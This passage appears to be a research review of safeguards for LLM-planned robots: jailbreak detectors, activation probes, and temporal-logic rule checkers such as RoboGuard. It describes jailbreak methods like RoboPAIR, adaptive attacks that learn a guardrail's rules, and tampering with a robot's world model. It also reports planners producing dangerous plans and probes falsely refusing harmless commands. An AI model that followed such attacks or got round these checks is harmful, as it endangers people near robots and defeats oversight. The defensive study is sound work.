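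The general data consist of 12,468 harmless questions about photographs and 28,000 jailbreaks, some with images. The researchers tested J-DAPT in three settings: a self-driving car, an autonomous vessel and a four-legged robot on a construction site. For the car and the vessel, they took the harmless training and test examples from different datasets. For the four-legged robot, they split a single set of 84 videos in half.

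J-DAPT works in five steps:

1. CLIP, a neural network that represents text and images in the same way, turns the request and the camera images into embeddings.
2. An attention layer combines the two, using the text to decide which visual information to weight most heavily. J-DAPT keeps the original embeddings alongside the result.
3. A classifier learns to distinguish general examples from robot examples. General examples that look more like robot data then count for more in training.
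4. A method called CORAL adjusts the general embeddings so that they vary in the same way as the robot embeddings.
5. A second classifier learns from the adjusted examples to separate safe requests from unsafe ones.

Step 4 replaces each general embedding e with

e′ = C_R^(1/2) C_G^(−1/2) e,

where C_G and C_R are the covariance matrices of the general and robot embeddings. If the numbers in an embedding vary independently, this divides each one by its standard deviation in the general data and multiplies it by its standard deviation in the robot data.

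J-DAPT uses the request and the images rather than the planner's activations, so it also works with models available only through an API, such as GPT-4o, which was the four-legged robot's planner.

Simple classifiers, trained for comparison on the general data alone, were right 56% of the time for the car, 73% for the vessel and 57% for the four-legged robot when given only text. Guessing would give 50%. Simply adding the image embeddings lowered accuracy to 52% for the car and 53% for the vessel. Neither the attention layer nor the adaptation was reliable alone, but together they brought accuracy close to 100% in all three settings.

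J-DAPT takes about 0.08 seconds per request on a desktop computer with one graphics card. The researchers also asked general-purpose models to identify the attacks on the car. Several were right every time, but even the fastest model with comparable accuracy took about ten times as long, and one large model needed up to 250 seconds when it received every video frame and reasoned before answering. An extra second may not matter if the robot checks an instruction once before it starts, but would matter if it repeated the check with every new camera image.

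### Why a score near 100% needs caution

J-DAPT passed a harder test than Pinpoint in one respect, because its training data contained no attacks on robots. But in its test set, a single LLM wrote the openly malicious requests and an automated method called RoboPAIR produced the jailbreaks. The safe examples came from other sources, such as questions from driving datasets for the car. A detector could therefore do well partly by recognising the style of machine-written attacks. A better test would include harmless requests that sound alarming, such as asking the car to drive towards a group of people waiting to be picked up.

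Marchiori and colleagues report accuracy and speed but no false-positive rate, and their accuracy figures may cover only the attacks. Half of the test examples were safe, so a model that never raised an alarm would be right half the time on the whole set, yet they give accuracies near 0% to 20% for some of the small general-purpose models. If only attacks were counted, a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. If the whole set was counted, 100% accuracy would mean no false alarms.

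The small number of test examples is another limitation. If each of the 42 test videos from the construction site provided one safe example, a detector with an actual false-positive rate of about 7% could still raise no false alarms.

When the researchers replaced CLIP in J-DAPT with a similar network called BLIP, accuracy in the car setting fell to 0%. They note that reversing the detector's answers would make them all correct. But a robot maker would learn that the answers need reversing only by testing the detector on known attacks, and J-DAPT is meant for robots that have no such examples. Setting up J-DAPT on a new robot therefore requires at least a few realistic attacks for testing, as well as harmless recordings for training.

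Marchiori and colleagues also assume that the attacker can change the text but not the scene or the sensors, so their results do not cover misleading signs or tampered camera images. Detecting a scene that is unusual but not part of an attack is a separate problem.

### When camera images help

An independent comparison found weaker results for input monitors, although it did not include Pinpoint or J-DAPT. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) attached different monitors to the same simulated household robot. They tested each monitor with 300 safe tasks and 300 dangerous ones disguised using five kinds of attack.

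Adding the robot's camera image to the text made two guard models miss more attacks. When checking the input, Llama Guard 3 Vision, which also accepts images, missed 40% of the attacks with the text alone and 54% with the image added. The miss rate of EMBGuard, a guard model designed for robots, rose from 33% to 64%. The researchers suggest that the request looks safer because the image mostly shows ordinary household objects. The same effect may explain why images lowered the accuracy of Marchiori and colleagues' simple classifiers.

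The image also reduced Llama Guard's false alarms, from 2.7% of safe tasks to 1.7%. It may therefore have made the model less likely to flag any request, rather than worse at telling safe requests from dangerous ones. Comparing the two versions at the same false-positive rate would show whether this is so.

The kind of attack affected detection as much as the image did. Using text alone, Llama Guard missed 15% of RoboPAIR's attacks but 67% of harmful requests rewritten in innocent words. EMBGuard was weaker against RoboPAIR, missing 65% of its attacks and 35% of the rewritten requests. J-DAPT's tests relied on RoboPAIR for their jailbreaks, but a detector's success against RoboPAIR is weak evidence of how it would handle other attacks.

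Images are essential when the danger lies only in the scene. *HomeGuard* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a monitor trained on pairs of edited photographs in which the instruction stays the same but the hazard changes. For example, the bowl in the microwave is metal in one picture and ceramic in the other. HomeGuard first checks the instruction for malicious intent, then locates the objects the robot will handle, looks for hazards around them, and finally decides whether the task is safe.

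The larger version of HomeGuard detected 91% of dangerous scenes in the researchers' own test, with false alarms on 13% of 272 safe scenes. It identified the correct hazard in only 75% of dangerous scenes, so some of its correct alarms were based on the wrong hazard. Removing the part of the training that rewarded locating the relevant objects raised the smaller version's false-alarm rate from 22% to 42%. Each check takes the larger version about ten seconds.

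On SafeAgentBench, the larger version of HomeGuard detected 81% of dangerous cases and raised false alarms on 31% of safe ones. SafeAgentBench uses images from a simulator, while HomeGuard was trained on edited photographs of real rooms. A robot with different cameras or surroundings would need its own tests.

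## Do the model's internal activations reveal danger that the words hide?

"Put the unopened can of soup in the hot pan" contains no alarming words, but the can may burst. An LLM's training text probably covers this danger, and its activations may reflect it even if the LLM writes the plan without a warning. If so, a monitor that uses the activations could catch physical dangers that a text filter misses. Pinpoint, the drone monitor, already classifies activations, but its tests don't show whether it detects more than suspicious wording.

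The simplest way to find out is to train a linear danger probe, which uses the model's activations to estimate whether carrying out the instruction would cause harm. Researchers train other classifiers on activations to find backdoors and to predict when a VLA will fail at its task.

### How a linear probe works

An LLM processes text through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. At each layer, every token has a vector h of activations, typically a few thousand numbers. A linear probe applies the classifier formula given earlier to one of these vectors:

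p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The vector w contains one weight for each activation. The product w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, b shifts the total, and σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. Suppose there were only two activations, with w = (2, −1) and b = −1. An instruction with h = (1.5, 0.5) would give a total of 1.5 and a probability of 0.82. An instruction with h = (0.2, 0.4) would give a total of −1 and a probability of 0.27.

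Training a probe takes four steps and leaves the LLM itself unchanged:

1. Collect instructions with labels, y = 1 for dangerous and y = 0 for safe.
2. Run the LLM on each instruction and save the activations at one layer, often those of the last token, as in Pinpoint.
3. Rescale each activation so that it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the training examples.
4. Find the w and b that minimise

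−Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + ‖w‖² / 2C.

The sum is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The last term penalises large weights. Without it, the probe could memorise the training examples, because a probe often has several times more weights than examples. A smaller C makes the penalty stronger.

Engineers usually choose the layer by training a probe on each one and comparing the probes' accuracy. The best layer tends to be past the middle of the model. This choice should not use the test data, because the best of several dozen probes will look good partly by luck. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) applies linear probes to records of whole tasks carried out by LLM agents. It selects both the layer and C on separate parts of the training data and scores the test data only once.

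The usual threshold is p = 0.5, but engineers can move it or calibrate it on safe instructions. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) chose the threshold for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks by minimising a weighted average of error rates. They gave false alarms on ordinary requests ten times the weight of missed attacks, because attacks are very rare.

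### Separating content danger from physical danger

*When Words Are Safe But Actions Kill* introduces PRISM, a linear probe for household instructions. Its researchers used 600 tasks from SafeAgentBench, 300 safe and 300 dangerous, and sorted the dangerous ones with a list of 25 keywords. They classed the 113 tasks that contained a keyword as content dangers and the other 187 as physical dangers. The paper calls the two groups "textual jailbreaks" and "physical jailbreaks", although a task can belong to either group without any attempt to trick the model.

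The weights of a probe define a direction in the space of activations, the one in which p rises fastest. The researchers trained one probe to separate content dangers from safe tasks and another to separate physical dangers from the same safe tasks. If the LLM represented both as a single general idea of danger, the two directions should be similar. The angle θ between them follows from

cos θ = (w_c · w_p) / (‖w_c‖ ‖w_p‖),

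where w_c and w_p are the weights for content and physical danger. An angle of 0° means the directions are identical, and 90° means they have nothing in common. The angle was 76° for Qwen2.5-3B, an LLM with about 3 billion parameters, 77° for Phi-3.5-mini and 71° for SmolLM2-1.7B.

These angles look large, but they prove little by themselves. Each probe for Qwen2.5-3B had about 2,000 weights and fewer than 500 examples. With so few examples, two probes trained on the same kind of danger could also point in quite different directions. The researchers therefore ran a random-split test. They shuffled the 300 dangerous tasks, divided them into random groups of 113 and 187, trained a probe on each group and measured the angle. After 200 repetitions, they compared the real angle with the random ones:

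z = (θ_real − μ_random) / σ_random

Here μ_random and σ_random are the mean and standard deviation of the random angles. For Qwen2.5-3B, the real groups were further apart than chance would explain. The researchers did not complete the test for the larger Qwen2.5 models.

The random-split test rules out chance, but the content probe may still partly detect keywords, because keywords determined how the tasks were grouped. "Break" alone appears in 34 of the 113 content dangers and in only one safe task. A random split spreads such words across both groups, so it can't reveal this problem. The size of the angle also depends on how the directions are estimated. Using the difference between the average activations of dangerous and safe tasks, instead of probe weights, gave angles of only 33° to 59°.

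The distinction still matters when training a probe. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the probe trained only on content dangers detected 87% to 91% of them but 20% to 33% of physical dangers. The probe trained only on physical dangers generalized better, detecting 68% to 85% of content dangers. A probe trained only on openly harmful requests, which are easy to find in chatbot datasets, would therefore probably miss most requests like the one about the soup can. PRISM avoids this by training a single probe on both kinds of danger.

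### PRISM's results on SafeAgentBench

The researchers tested PRISM with five-fold cross-validation. They divided the tasks into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. For comparison, they asked each LLM directly whether each task was safe, a method known as an LLM judge. They also trained a classifier that used only word counts, giving more weight to rarer words.

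| Method | Content dangers detected | Physical dangers detected | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, four Qwen2.5 models | 93.8–97.3% | 79.1–82.4% | 11.7–13.7% |
| LLM judge, same four models | 98.2–100% | 84.5–95.7% | 24.7–39.0% |
| Word counts | 94.7% | 70.1% | 19.7% |

PRISM's overall accuracy was 86.2% to 87.7% and hardly changed between the 3-billion-parameter model and the 32-billion-parameter one. Larger judges detected more physical dangers than smaller ones but also raised more false alarms.

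PRISM's lower false-alarm rate is less of an advantage than it seems. PRISM learned from 480 tasks in each round, while the judges received no training examples. The two methods also make different trade-offs between false alarms and missed dangers. When the researchers lowered PRISM's threshold on Qwen2.5-3B until it raised as many false alarms as the judge (27.3%), PRISM detected 91.4% of physical dangers and the judge detected 86.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant. PRISM's clearer benefit is that engineers can adjust its threshold, whereas this judge outputs only "safe" or "unsafe".

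PRISM also raised far fewer false alarms than the judge on two other collections of instructions, SafeText (7.6% against 65.7%) and EARBench (16.6% against 74.6%). It used a newly trained probe for each collection, so the results show that the procedure works on other data, but not that an already trained probe would work on instructions from a new source.

### A test that single words can't solve

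The word-count classifier has no understanding of physics, yet it reached the 79.8% accuracy mentioned earlier. On Qwen2.5-3B, it even detected slightly more content dangers than PRISM did. PRISM did better on that model's physical dangers, detecting 11 percentage points more with a false-alarm rate 6 points lower, but most of the physical cases could still be classified correctly from the words alone.

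The researchers therefore built a second benchmark in which no single word shows whether an instruction is dangerous. They combined 48 household objects with 38 places to put them. An instruction is dangerous only if a property of the object and a property of the place together cause harm, for example by starting a fire, bursting a container or contaminating food. They kept 650 combinations, chosen so that every object and every place appears in both safe and dangerous instructions. They used different sentence patterns and endings to produce 10,000 instructions, about half of them dangerous.

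Four made-up instructions show the principle:

| | Put it in the hot pan | Put it in the salad bowl |
|---|---|---|
| Unopened can of soup | Dangerous: the can may burst | Safe |
| Raw chicken | Safe | Dangerous: it contaminates the salad |

Each object and each place appears once in a safe instruction and once in a dangerous one, so whether an instruction is dangerous depends on the combination of object and place and can't be determined by counting words.

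When the researchers split the 10,000 instructions at random, a classifier using word counts had an AUC of 0.497, no better than chance, while the probe at layer 25 reached 0.905. But many of the test instructions were rewordings of combinations in the training set, so the probe could have memorised that "can" with "pan" is dangerous without representing anything about heat or pressure.

The physics-free control measures how well a probe can do by memorisation alone. The researchers reassigned the "safe" and "dangerous" labels among the combinations, keeping the same balance for each object and place, and trained the same kind of probe on them. The new labels have no physical basis, so a probe can learn them only by memorising combinations. The probe trained on these labels had an AUC of 0.735, so much of the original probe's 0.905 could have come from memorisation.

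In the stricter version of the test, all the instructions for a given combination were in the same set, either training or test.

| Method | AUC, random split | AUC, new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.497 | 0.254 |
| Physics-free control | 0.735 | 0.398 |
| PRISM | 0.905 | 0.718 |

Two of the scores for new combinations are below 0.5 because of the balancing. Suppose the test case is the soup can in the hot pan. In the other three made-up instructions, the can and the pan each appear only in a safe one. A classifier that relies on words would therefore wrongly call the test case safe, and it would also misclassify each of the other three when that one is the test case. This makes the control's 0.398 a better baseline than 0.5, and PRISM's 0.718 is well above it. This is fairly good evidence that the activations contain some information about how objects and places interact.

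The probe was tested on new combinations of familiar objects and places, so the result is little evidence of how well it would handle an appliance that never appeared in training. The researchers also chose layer 25 using the random split, which may have raised the score somewhat. They used a table they wrote by hand to decide which combinations were dangerous, and they report no independent check of it.

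The probe is also far from accurate enough for a household robot to rely on alone when deciding which requests to refuse. On a fixed sample of 2,000 of these instructions, it detected 69% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 35% of the safe ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of safe instructions it let through, was 0.671. Qwen2.5 judges with 3 to 72 billion parameters scored lower, from 0.538 to 0.577. They missed fewer of the dangerous instructions, between 3% and 13%, but flagged 71% to 89% of the safe ones, so a robot could not rely on them alone either.

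### What the instruction leaves out

PRISM uses only the written instruction, not the scene or the plan, so it could not detect the fork in the lunch box.

The plan can also create a danger that the instruction does not require. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) gives the example of asking a robot to put down a knife when a child is nearby. The request is sensible, but a plan that leaves the knife within the child's reach is dangerous. The best planner of the 23 models tested failed to produce a workable plan in only 0.4% of tasks, but 28.3% of its plans were dangerous. A probe that correctly classified the instructions as safe would miss these dangerous plans.

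A probe could in principle use later activations, taken after the model receives camera images or while it writes the plan. *Agent Safety From Within* moves toward this by classifying the whole record of a task. It reports that the activations indicate risk more reliably than guard models' outputs.

Monitoring activations may also be useful for VLAs, because they usually have no written plan to check. *Concept-Based Dictionary Learning for Inference-Time Safety in Vision Language Action Models* (2026) describes a method that looks for unsafe concepts in a VLA's internal representations and intervenes while the model runs. The paper argues that this is more manageable for a robot than for a chatbot, because the number of unsafe concepts is small compared with the range of harmless tasks. It reports a substantial drop in harmful actions, with little effect on ordinary tasks. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered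 Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, questions whether a shift in activations reliably predicts unsafe behavior, and calls for tests that measure the consequences of the robot's actions.

### Traces of jailbreaks in chatbots

There is more research on detecting jailbreaks from the activations of general language models. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, studied eight models, including versions of GPT-J, Llama 3.1 and Mistral as well as Mamba2, which has a different architecture. For each layer, they arranged the activations in a three-dimensional block X, with one dimension for the prompts, one for the positions of the tokens and one for the individual activations. They then approximated the block as a sum of 20 simple patterns:

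X ≈ Σ aᵣ ∘ bᵣ ∘ cᵣ, summed over r = 1 to 20.

Here aᵣ records how strongly pattern r appears in each prompt, bᵣ where it appears in the text, and cᵣ which activations it involves. The symbol ∘ means multiplying the three lists together to fill the block. This reduces each prompt to 20 numbers, one from each aᵣ, which a small classifier uses to separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts. The method worked well in all eight models, often from the early layers onwards.

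Kadali and Papalexakis also tried to stop jailbreaks by skipping the layers where the classifier gave a jailbreak probability above 0.7. On a version of Llama 3.1 8B without its safety training, this blocked 78 of 100 jailbreaks and disrupted the answers to 6 of 100 harmless prompts. A garbled answer to a jailbreak counted as blocked, which is reasonable for a chatbot, but a robot might execute part of a garbled plan. The study involved no robot. Its jailbreaks were mostly role-play and instructions to ignore safety rules, and none were refined by an automated search.

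FrameShield, a method by Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, separates the goal of a prompt from its framing. For example, an attacker may present a request for help with cheating in an exam as a scene in a film script. The researchers trained a small network on pairs of prompts that shared either a goal or a framing, so that it learned to represent the two separately. FrameShield then compares the framing v of a new prompt with that of about 1,200 harmless ones:

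s = ‖z − PPᵀz‖², where z = W(v − μ)

Here μ is the average harmless framing, and W rescales the data so that every direction varies equally, as in the Mahalanobis distance. P contains the directions that account for 80% of the variation among harmless prompts. Subtracting PPᵀz removes these directions, so the score measures only departures in directions where harmless prompts barely vary. The alarm threshold is the 95th percentile of the scores expected for harmless prompts.

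FrameShield was 74% to 94% accurate on eight LLMs when the layer was chosen separately for each model. An earlier activation-based method, JBShield, scored 59% to 75%. Because FrameShield ignores the goal of a request, it can detect a familiar trick used for a new purpose, which could help against robot jailbreaks. For the same reason, it would probably miss the soup can request, which is phrased like any other kitchen instruction. Farzam and colleagues did not test it on a robot either.

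### Do probes detect harm or just wording?

Chatbot research also shows how badly a probe can fail on unfamiliar text. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the same datasets. The probes detected between 0% and 43% of the requests in two unfamiliar datasets of harmful requests. On the familiar datasets, classifiers that counted words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes.

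The researchers then replaced the harmful part of each request with something harmless, such as changing "bomb" to "bread" in a question about how to make one. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless questions. When the researchers also changed the phrasing, most of the false alarms disappeared. The probes had evidently learned the usual wording of harmful requests in their training data. They also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a computer program. A kitchen robot with such a probe might refuse harmless commands like "kill the lights" or "beat the eggs".

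Training on more varied data seems to help. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) used 13 datasets of chatbot prompts and tested each probe on a dataset left out of its training. Even on two of the harder datasets, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B had AUCs of about 0.80. These AUCs are not directly comparable with the detection rates above, because a probe can rank dangerous requests above safe ones and still miss most of the dangerous ones if its threshold is wrong for the new data.

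David and Fomin also improved detection with little extra computation. After the user's message, they added a short instruction asking the model to classify the input, took the activations at the end of that instruction, and then removed it so that the model's reply stayed the same. On the two harder datasets, the AUC rose to about 0.90, although the average gain across datasets was at most 4 percentage points. The instruction worked about as well with the meaningless labels "A" and "B" as with "malicious" and "benign". A robot's planner could use the same technique, but nobody has shown that it helps detect physical dangers.

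### Putting a probe on a robot

A robot maker that rents its planner can't probe its activations, but could give the same instruction to a small open-weight model and probe that instead. PRISM would suit this arrangement because it estimates the danger of the instruction rather than anything specific to the planner. On Qwen2.5-7B, each check took about 0.06 seconds, half as long as asking the same model for a judgment.

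A recent experiment suggests that the activations behind a model's original answer may add little for some purposes. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, trained monitors to detect whether a user's hint or an injected instruction had changed a model's answer. Some monitors used the original activations. Others used activations from the same model after the researchers had reworded the conversation, changed its format or added a new system prompt. The original activations gave the best results, but improved the AUC by at most 0.014 over the best alternative. They helped more when rewording the input changed the model's behaviour. The experiment did not test whether a different model could replace the original, which is what a robot maker that rents its planner would need.

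Probes can also miss danger in long prompts. A planner's prompt may contain pages of notes about the building, with one dangerous sentence among them. Kramár and colleagues found that a linear probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts. A probe that averaged over short stretches of text and used the highest average missed only 3%, although it was no longer a simple linear probe.

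Like Pinpoint, a probe usually needs retraining when the model changes. The best layer also varies between models. For PRISM, it was layer 27 of 36 in Qwen2.5-3B but layer 26 of 48 in the 14-billion-parameter version. The robot maker can reuse its labelled instructions, but has to collect new activations, choose a layer and recalibrate the threshold. Kramár and colleagues also report that their probes did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt their prompts to a defence.

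## Can written rules stop a harmful plan before the robot moves?

A rule checker examines the planner's commands instead of the user's wording or the model's activations, so clever wording affects the result only if it changes the plan. The checker also needs no examples of attacks.

Some rules are about a single command, such as a ban on inspecting a drill. Others are about the order of commands, such as a rule that a robot may drive through a doorway but should not stop there and block the exit. Engineers often write both kinds in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about sequences of events.

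### Three rules and two plans

An LTL formula is built from statements that are true or false at each step of a plan. Here, each statement is a command with its target, such as goto(doorway), which is true only at the step when the robot drives to the doorway. The symbol ! means "not", & means "and", | means "or", and -> means "if … then". Four more symbols refer to time. G means "at every step", F means "now or at some later step", X means "at the next step", and a U b means that a stays true until b becomes true.

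Suppose a wheeled robot is working on an office floor and a person is standing in region_3. Three rules might be:

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Never go to the person | G(!goto(region_3)) |
| Never inspect the drill | G(!inspect(drill)) |
| If you enter the doorway, leave it later | G(goto(doorway) -> F(!goto(doorway))) |

Software joins the three formulas with & and converts the result into an automaton, a simple machine that is always in one of a fixed set of states. Each command w moves it from its current state q to the next one, q′ = δ(q, w), where δ is a table of all the possible moves. These rules need only three states:

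- **Clear:** the plan has broken no rule, and the robot has nothing left to do. The automaton starts here.
- **Waiting:** the robot has entered the doorway and still has to leave.
- **Violated:** the plan has broken a rule. No later command can change this.

A plan passes if the automaton is in the "clear" state after the last command.

| Step | Safe plan | State | Unsafe plan | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
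| Start | | Clear | | Clear |
| 1 | goto(doorway) | Waiting | goto(doorway) | Waiting |
| 2 | goto(region_1) | Clear | inspect(drill) | Violated |
| 3 | inspect(chair) | Clear | goto(region_1) | Violated |

The safe plan passes, and the unsafe plan fails even though its last command is harmless. A plan that stopped after step 1 would also fail, because it would end in the "waiting" state with the robot in the doorway.

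However, the doorway rule is flawed because it requires only that some later command be something other than goto(doorway). A plan that sent the robot to the doorway and then reported "done" to the user would pass, even though the robot would still be blocking the exit. A better formula would require the robot to go somewhere else, for example G(goto(doorway) -> F(goto(region_1) | goto(region_2))). An automaton applies a formula exactly as written, so mistakes like this are easy to make and hard to notice.

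### Rules written by people

In *Plug in the Safety Chip*, Yang, Raman and colleagues (2024) used linear temporal logic (LTL) to check an LLM that chooses a robot's commands one at a time. A person writes each rule in English, an LLM translates it into LTL, and an expert checks the translation. If the next command would break a rule, the "safety chip" blocks it and sends the LLM an explanation so that it can choose another command.

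The researchers tested the chip with GPT-4 on simulated household tasks, using one to five rules at a time. When GPT-4 received the rules only in its prompt, it broke at least one rule in 44% of runs. With the chip, but without an expert checking the formulas, it obeyed all the rules in 84% of runs in one set of tests and 94% in the other. With expert-checked formulas, it obeyed all the rules in every run and still completed the task in 98% of runs.

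In tests on a Spot robot dog with up to ten rules, the chip again prevented every violation. Putting the rules in the prompt instead worked in 34% of runs, and in none with more than five rules.

The perfect scores are unsurprising because Yang and colleagues assumed that the formulas were correct and that the system always knew the true state of every object. Under those conditions, an automaton cannot miss a violation. The drop to 84% without the expert's check is more informative because it shows how much the method depends on the translation. Someone also has to write suitable rules for each setting, which is practical in a factory but much less so in a home where people and objects keep moving.

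### RoboGuard: rules for the current scene

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, have an LLM write the detailed rules while the robot works. Their system, RoboGuard, takes a few general rules in English and turns them into LTL formulas for the robot's current surroundings:

1. Before the robot starts work, engineers give RoboGuard the general rules and a list of the robot's functions. The main tests used three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas.
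2. The robot's mapping software maintains a world model in the form of a graph. Some points in the graph are regions where the robot can drive, and others are objects or people. The connections show which regions adjoin and where the robot can reach each object.
3. An LLM receives the general rules and the graph. It considers each rule step by step and writes formulas for this scene, with its reasons. If a person is in ground_21, for example, it might write G(!goto(ground_21)).
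4. Software joins the formulas into one, φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ, where ∧ means "and", and converts it into an automaton.
5. The automaton checks the planner's commands. If they pass, the robot executes the plan. If they fail, RoboGuard returns φ_safe in place of the plan.

The LLM in step 3 never receives the user's prompt, so a jailbreak that works on the planner cannot reach it directly. Ravichandran and colleagues call it the "root-of-trust" LLM. In their tests, this LLM and the planner were both GPT-4o, and only the input differed.

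The paper describes step 5 as following the user's wishes as far as safety allows. But the published algorithm either keeps the whole plan or discards it, so a single forbidden command stops a long and otherwise useful task.

### How many attacks RoboGuard stops

The researchers tested RoboGuard on seven harmful behaviours, including driving into a person, blocking an emergency exit, secretly watching someone and looking for an object to use as a weapon. They wrote ten versions of each request, or 70 prompts in all, and ran each prompt in three simulated environments (a small indoor space, a large indoor space and an outdoor area), for 210 attempts per type of attack. The simulated maps came from real places, with objects and regions added or removed at random.

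The strongest attacks used RoboPAIR, the automated jailbreak method also used in the tests of input monitors. The non-adaptive version prepared its prompts against the planner alone, while the adaptive versions attacked the guarded robot directly and learned from each failure.

| Attack | Attack success without RoboGuard | Attack success with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
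| Fixed jailbreak text | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, non-adaptive | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, sees RoboGuard's decisions | – | 2.5% |
| RoboPAIR, sees decisions and world model | – | 2.9% |
| RoboPAIR, sees decisions and generated rules | – | 3.8% |
| RoboPAIR, sees all of these | – | 5.2% |

These figures come from the latest version of the paper, which *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* accepted in February 2026. The abstract and the project page, also titled *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2026), give the remaining attack success rate as below 3%, but the introduction still has the first version's figure of under 2.5%.

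Knowing the rules helps an attacker somewhat, because they can look for a harmful plan that the rules don't forbid. But even with full access, attacks succeeded far less often than they did against the unguarded planner, where the success rate was 92.3%.

The rule-writing LLM depends heavily on step-by-step reasoning. In a separate test in the office building, RoboPAIR succeeded in 4.3% of attempts against the normal version of RoboGuard and in 12.8% when the LLM wrote its formulas without reasoning first. Making the LLM's output more random had no effect when it reasoned first, but raised attack success to 25.7% when it didn't.

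Ravichandran and colleagues also tested RoboGuard on a Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner, using 35 harmful prompts, five for each behaviour. RoboPAIR succeeded every time without RoboGuard and never with it. They attribute the better result than in simulation to easier scenes, since they could make the simulated ones increasingly difficult. With only 35 prompts, RoboPAIR's true success rate against RoboGuard could still be several percent.

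RoboGuard didn't block any of the safe tasks in simulation or on the Jackal. However, each setting had only ten safe tasks, and most were simple errands such as finding somewhere to sit or counting the chairs. Few came close to breaking a rule, so the result is weak evidence about false alarms. Tasks that require a robot to approach people to help them would be a harder test, because a rule against harming people could easily become a ban on going near them.

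The general rules can change with the job. For a disaster-response robot, the researchers dropped the privacy rule and added one against obstructing first responders. For a construction robot, they kept the rules on privacy and harm but let the robot enter hazardous areas. Across these two tests, RoboGuard allowed one unsafe plan and blocked none of the safe tasks, which included checking on injured people.

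Each check takes one LLM query and about 4,300 tokens, while the adaptive attacks took 15 queries and 20,000 to 53,000 tokens. Ravichandran and colleagues present this difference as an extra burden on attackers, but an attacker may be able to reuse a prompt that works, whereas the robot must run a new check whenever its plan or surroundings change.

### What the guarantee covers

RoboGuard is mathematically guaranteed to allow only plans that satisfy φ_safe, whatever the planner proposes. This guarantee holds against any jailbreak because it depends on the automaton, not on the prompt.

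The guarantee covers only the hazards described in φ_safe, so if the rule-writing LLM leaves one out, the automaton will approve a plan that includes it. Ravichandran and colleagues report that all of RoboGuard's failures began with unsuitable formulas. Some of the missing rules involved complicated sequences of events, and others required a finer understanding of the scene, such as recognising that a hammer can be a weapon.

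A rule can also be incomplete because goto is not the only command that moves the robot. Another command drives to a region and looks for new objects, and inspect drives to wherever the object is. If a chair stands next to the person in region_3, G(!goto(region_3)) does not stop inspect(chair) from taking the robot there. The goto command also plans the route, but the automaton checks only the destination, so a rule that forbids the person's region as a destination does not stop the robot from driving through it on the way to somewhere else.

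The rules also depend on the world model. In one test on the Jackal, the researchers told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The world model contained no people at first, so RoboGuard wrote no rule to protect anyone and allowed the robot to explore. When the mapping software detected a person and added them to the world model, RoboGuard wrote a new rule and blocked the plan to drive at them.

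RoboGuard stopped this attack because it repeats its check as the world model changes. A single check at the start would have approved the exploration and missed the collision. But if the mapping software had not recognised the person, RoboGuard would not have written the rule. The robot might still have stopped if it had ordinary collision avoidance, which detects obstacles without identifying them, but there is no similar backup for the fork hidden in the lunch box.

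Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can alter the world model could defeat RoboGuard without deceiving the planner or the rule-writing LLM. They say that preventing this requires separate safeguards for the robot's perception. They also note that LTL may be a poor choice where the danger depends on physical dynamics. For example, a formula over commands can forbid a robot to approach a person, but it can't naturally express how hard the robot may brake.

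### Do LLMs notice dangers that nobody points out?

Even with a complete world model, RoboGuard works only if an LLM can tell which facts about the scene matter. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* measured a closely related ability with DESPITE, a benchmark of 12,279 planning tasks. The benchmark gives an LLM the relevant facts but not the rules that define what is dangerous.

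In the example of the knife and the child, the LLM's task description includes the fact child_near(table). The hidden part of the task says that placing the knife on the table is dangerous when that fact is true. A program keeps count of the dangers that a plan triggers. If dᵢ is the count after action i, then

dᵢ = dᵢ₋₁ + δₐ if action a is dangerous in the current state, and dᵢ = dᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

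Here δₐ is the amount of danger that the action adds. A plan is safe if it achieves the goal and the final count is no higher than a set limit, which is zero in DESPITE. Leaving the knife on the table raises the count to 1, so that plan is unsafe. Opening a drawer, putting the knife inside and closing the drawer achieves the same goal with a count of 0. The program returns the same result for a given plan every time, unlike an LLM asked to judge it.

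The researchers tested 23 models on 1,044 of the harder tasks. These five almost always found a workable plan:

| Model | Workable plans | Share of workable plans that were safe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 99.5% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.6% | 71.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (thinking) | 99.3% | 56.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 48.2% |

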